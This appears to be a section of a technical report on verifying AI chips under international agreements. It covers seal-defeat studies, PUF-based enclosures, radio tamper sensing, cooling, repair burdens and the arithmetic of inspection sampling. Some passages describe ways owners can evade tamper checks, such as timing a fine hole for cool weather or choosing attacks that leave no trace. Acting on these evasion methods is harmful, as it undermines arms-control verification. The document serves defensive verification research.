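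An X-ray image shows what lies beneath a chip or inside a connector, where someone could hide an interposer. Ordinary X-ray equipment for circuit boards shows solder joints and wiring but cannot resolve individual transistors. To find an altered circuit inside the chip, an inspector would need a far more detailed scan and a way to compare it with the design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists that comparison as an open research problem.

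Inspectors can also read the firmware from the board's flash chip and compare its hash with the manufacturer's. They should read it with their own equipment, because altered software could return a copy of the original file. This check finds altered firmware only if the owner has left it in place. It would also be incomplete on an H100, because the server's driver supplies some of the firmware at every start.

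An electrical fingerprint is a measurement of how a board's wiring responds to a test signal. When a signal travelling along a wire reaches a point where the impedance changes from Z₁ to Z₂, part of it bounces back:

reflected share of the voltage = (Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁)

If an attacker adds a 60-ohm section to a 50-ohm line, about 9 percent of the voltage of a pulse sent down the line reflects back, and the delay shows how far away the change is. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) mentions a proposal to detect probes this way on the lines between a processor and neighbouring chips. On an H100, the memory lines run inside the package, so an inspector could test only the connections that leave it. A glitching board would alter the reading while attached to the power supply, but the reading might return to normal once the owner had removed the board and replaced any missing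 capacitors.

Every board differs slightly, so the manufacturer would have to record each fingerprint before shipping and keep it out of the owner's reach. Age, temperature and legitimate repairs change the reading, so an inspector has to allow some difference from the recorded fingerprint, and an attacker can try to keep the effects of tampering within that limit.

### How seals performed in tests

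A seal is meant to show that somebody got in, not to keep them out, and it reveals nothing until someone examines it. Roger Johnston tested seals for many years at Los Alamos and later Argonne, two US national laboratories. His teams counted a seal as defeated if they reached what it protected without leaving evidence that the seal's normal inspection would detect.

In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia defeated all 94 seals they studied, which ranged from adhesive tape to electronic devices. The attacks took between 3 seconds and 125 minutes, and one person could easily carry the tools for any of them. Price was a poor guide to security, since an extra dollar spent on a seal added less than a second to the average attack. In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) reported similar results for 198 additional seals. They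 found that simple changes to a seal or its use could often improve it dramatically, but that users almost never made them.

By 2010 the tests covered 244 designs, of which 19 percent played a role in nuclear safeguards, the checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, give these results:

| | Mean | Median |
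|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The inspectors may be a bigger weakness than the seals. At a 2006 symposium, 71 specialists in tamper detection examined packages, some of which a college student had opened using simple methods. Their answers were statistically no better than guesses. This suggests that experience alone does not make someone good at spotting tampering, although packages differ from sealed servers. Johnston and Warner recommend hands-on training in the likely attacks on each seal, and say that most of those attacks have cheap countermeasures.

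The attack times show that a manufacturer's assurance is weak evidence that a seal is hard to defeat. *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (Johnston, 2006) warns that makers, sellers and users all tend to overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat. However, the attack times come from people who had practised, and they do not measure how often a well-trained inspector would miss a defeated seal.

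### Seals in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used a coin-sized metal seal since the 1960s. An inspector threads a wire around a container or through a hatch and locks its ends inside a copper and brass cap. The inner surfaces of the cap carry unique markings, which inspectors record beforehand. On a later visit, the inspector examines the wire, cuts it and takes the seal back to headquarters, where staff compare the markings with the record. According to the IAEA's *Small Device Big Effect*, the agency verified more than 17,000 passive seals, which need no power, in 2021.

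The recorded markings make it harder to substitute a counterfeit, and the laboratory check does not depend on what an inspector can see on site. But the result comes only after the inspector has left. The IAEA has since introduced a seal that inspectors can verify in the field with a special reader. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes the need to balance security against cost and ease of use.

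Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting nuclear seals and round-the-clock cameras for AI chips. They accept that some Cold War seals are apparently breakable, but think it would be difficult to break the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection. The seals themselves would add little to that difficulty. At the mean time of 1.4 minutes per seal, one person could defeat 1,000 seals in about 23 hours, whereas glitching 1,000 AMD servers at five hours each would take 5,000 hours.

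The argument therefore depends mainly on the cameras and on the number of people who would have to keep quiet. Data centres usually have cameras, but the owner controls them, so an inspector who suspects the owner would need separate cameras that are protected against tampering. The IAEA puts seals on its own surveillance cameras for this reason.

### Enclosures that lose their key when damaged

An ordinary seal stores evidence of entry, which an attacker can try to hide. Johnston and Warner propose an "anti-evidence" seal that instead stores a secret when installed and deletes it when opened. The attacker then has no evidence to erase, and cannot restore the secret because they never knew it.

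*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler et al., 2018) applies a similar principle to a circuit board, using a cover that contains a fine mesh of electrodes. At start-up, a circuit checks the mesh for breaks and short circuits, then measures the capacitance between electrodes, which is the amount of charge they hold at a given voltage. Small manufacturing differences give each cover its own pattern of values, from which the circuit calculates a key to decrypt the device's sensitive data. This makes the cover a physical unclonable function (PUF), a component that produces a secret from its own physical irregularities.

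Drilling through the cover changes the capacitances, so the circuit can no longer calculate the key. Because the key does not have to be stored in powered memory, the cover doesn't need a battery, as bank security modules do, and it protects the data even while the device is switched off. Immler and colleagues showed that their design was feasible, but a working prototype is weaker evidence of security than a product that outside attackers have tried to break for years.

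Heat and humidity also change the capacitances. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes the difficulty of designing an error-correcting code that undoes these changes without also undoing the effects of an attack. Suppose a cover produces 128 values and the code can repair up to eight wrong ones. Warm weather changes six, so the device still starts. A large hole changes 20 and destroys the key. A very fine hole changes only five. In warm weather the total of 11 would be too many to repair, so an attacker would make the hole on a cool day, when it would go unnoticed.

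Petrie and Aarne identify further limits. Calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device, so the enclosure also needs sensors that respond within milliseconds. The key passes through wires and registers that an attacker might probe. Losing the key stops a chip from working only if the key protects something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware. If all the chips use the same firmware, one leaked copy could let tampered chips run without their keys.

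Garb, Obermaier and Ferres designed a security module called FORTRESS around such an enclosure, with procedures for shipping it and for creating a new key later, which would be useful after a repair. But an owner who can create a new key alone could also open the enclosure, alter the chip and enrol the enclosure again. An inspector or manufacturer would therefore have to authorise each new key.

### Listening for changes with radio waves

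A mesh has to surround whatever it protects, which is difficult for a whole server. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside a metal case. Radio waves sent from one to the other reflect off everything in the case, so an added wire or needle changes what the second antenna receives. Their main system measured signal strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. For each frequency, it compared the original strength a with the current strength b:

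difference = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

The difference is 0 if the two are equal and 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 if one is twice the other. The system averages these differences and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold.

To test the system, Staat and colleagues drilled holes in the lid of a working server, and a robot lowered a metal needle 1 millimetre thick through them to a depth of 40 millimetres. The test ran for ten days while the processors alternated between idling and full load. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions with a laboratory analyser, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips that cost less than $5 each. They used measurements from the same experiment to set the thresholds so that no normal measurement caused an alarm. A threshold fixed in advance might cause false alarms or miss more needles.

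The researchers chose the 117 positions from 170 places where the needle could enter, leaving out a region that the antennas covered poorly. If the system had missed the needle at all the other places, even the laboratory analyser would have detected it at only about 68 percent of the 170. Extra antennas could improve the coverage, but an attacker who knew the layout would aim for any remaining gap. The system is also less sensitive near the walls, because a thin needle had little effect until it was about 10 millimetres inside.

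The tests used only metal needles and ready-made holes. Staat and colleagues suggest that an attacker might try a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire. Like a bank's security module, the system also needs constant power and must treat any interruption as possible tampering.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who builds a copy of the computer, learns how tampering changes the radio signal, and transmits a false signal to hide the tampering. Its defense adds a panel of 64 small reflectors that the monitor can switch, so the attacker cannot predict the correct signal without knowing the reflectors' current settings.

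The panel also helps with a regulatory problem. The original method used a band 7 gigahertz wide, which could interfere with other radio services. With that band, the system missed none of the 250 insertions of a thinner needle into a desktop computer, but with a 20-megahertz band it missed 77.2 percent. Trying 50 random reflector settings at the same frequency reduced the misses to between 36 and 70 percent, depending on the setting.

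### Heat, repairs and cost

Petrie and Aarne note that an Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If a protective layer sits between the chip and its cooler, the extra temperature is:

temperature rise = power × thermal resistance

A layer with a resistance of 0.01 °C per watt would make a 25-watt chip only 0.25 °C hotter, but it would make a B200 12 °C hotter. A layer in that position therefore has to be very thin and conduct heat well.

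The alternative is to enclose the cooler too, which requires a way for heat to leave. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal foam that has no straight path for a probe, and using radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. Large temperature changes would make it harder to distinguish tampering from normal operation.

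Repairs favour small enclosures. Suppose 2 percent of accelerators fail each year. The chance that an enclosure holding k accelerators contains at least one failure is:

1 − 0.98ᵏ

The chance that at least one accelerator fails is 2 percent for a single accelerator and about 77 percent for a rack of 72. But large enclosures are easier to fit around existing equipment, and the owner could install spare accelerators and leave the failed ones in place. Petrie and Aarne expect spares to work better in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

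At the same failure rate, an owner of 100,000 accelerators would need about 2,000 repairs a year, or more than five a day. If every repair meant opening a sealed enclosure, an inspector would have to be there almost all the time. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel, which will receive sealed casks about once a day for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) says that handling every seal there would be an "onerous burden" for inspectors, and considers letting the operators do it. For AI chips, that would mean letting the party suspected of tampering handle the seals.

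Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept extra costs of 1 to 2 percent ordinarily, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation and 20 percent with strong political support. For a $30,000 accelerator, that is $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000. Radio chips at $5 each would fit easily within these budgets, so the main expense is more likely to be redesigned cooling, lost repairs and inspectors' time. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that still need to be developed. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best enclosures available today, though at an unknown cost per device.

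### How many chips to inspect

Nobody can take apart every accelerator in a large data centre, so inspectors would examine a random sample. Let f be the share of chips that the owner has tampered with, and s the chance that an inspection recognises a tampered chip. A randomly chosen chip then exposes the tampering with probability f × s. The probability that at least one of n inspected chips does so is:

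P = 1 − (1 − f × s)ⁿ

The table shows how many chips give a 95 percent chance of at least one discovery:

| Share tampered with (f) | Chance of recognition (s) | Chips to inspect (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 299 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 998 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 5,990 |
| 0.05% | 1 | 5,990 |
| Any | 0 | No number is enough |

The formula leaves out the size of the data centre because it assumes that the sample is a small part of a large population. If the owner has altered a single chip out of 100,000, that assumption fails, and even a perfect inspection would have to cover 95,000 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding it. The owner must also be unable to influence which chips the inspectors choose.

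The formula also assumes that each inspection succeeds or fails independently, which is doubtful when one owner uses the same technique on every chip. Suppose s = 0.3 because inspectors have a 30 percent chance of knowing how to recognise that technique. If they don't know, they will miss it on every chip, so P cannot exceed 30 percent however many chips they inspect.

False alarms add work. If 2 percent of untouched boards have solder marks from honest repairs, a sample of 299 would contain about six such boards and about three that the owner had tampered with. Inspectors would need a way to tell them apart before accusing anyone.

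The value of s depends mostly on what the attack leaves behind. For a glitching board that has to stay in the server, s is close to 1, and a sample of about 300 is reasonable. For an interposer that is present only three hours a year, s is about 0.03 percent. If 1 percent of the machines are affected, inspectors would need nearly 875,000 visits at random times for a 95 percent chance of finding an interposer in place.

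After the owner has removed the device, inspectors have to rely on a broken seal, damage or marks on the board. Suppose the owner defeats nine in ten seals without leaving a trace, inspectors notice tampering on half of the rest, and there are no other marks. Then s, the chance that inspection detects a tampered chip, is 0.05, and the required sample rises to 5,990. An enclosure that loses its key when opened could raise s considerably, provided the owner cannot enrol it again.

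For a software exploit or a copied key, s may be zero. These attacks don't require breaking a seal or enclosure, and if they also leave the hardware unchanged, as Fusée Gelée and Foreshadow did, even inspecting every chip would not detect them.

Inspectors should also not use an average value of s, because the owner chooses the attack. If half the available techniques always leave a visible trace and half never do, the average is 0.5 and the formula gives a sample of 598 chips. An owner who expects an inspection will choose a technique that leaves no trace. Any evidence would then have to come from sources other than the chip, such as the whistleblower programmes and staff interviews that Baker and colleagues propose.
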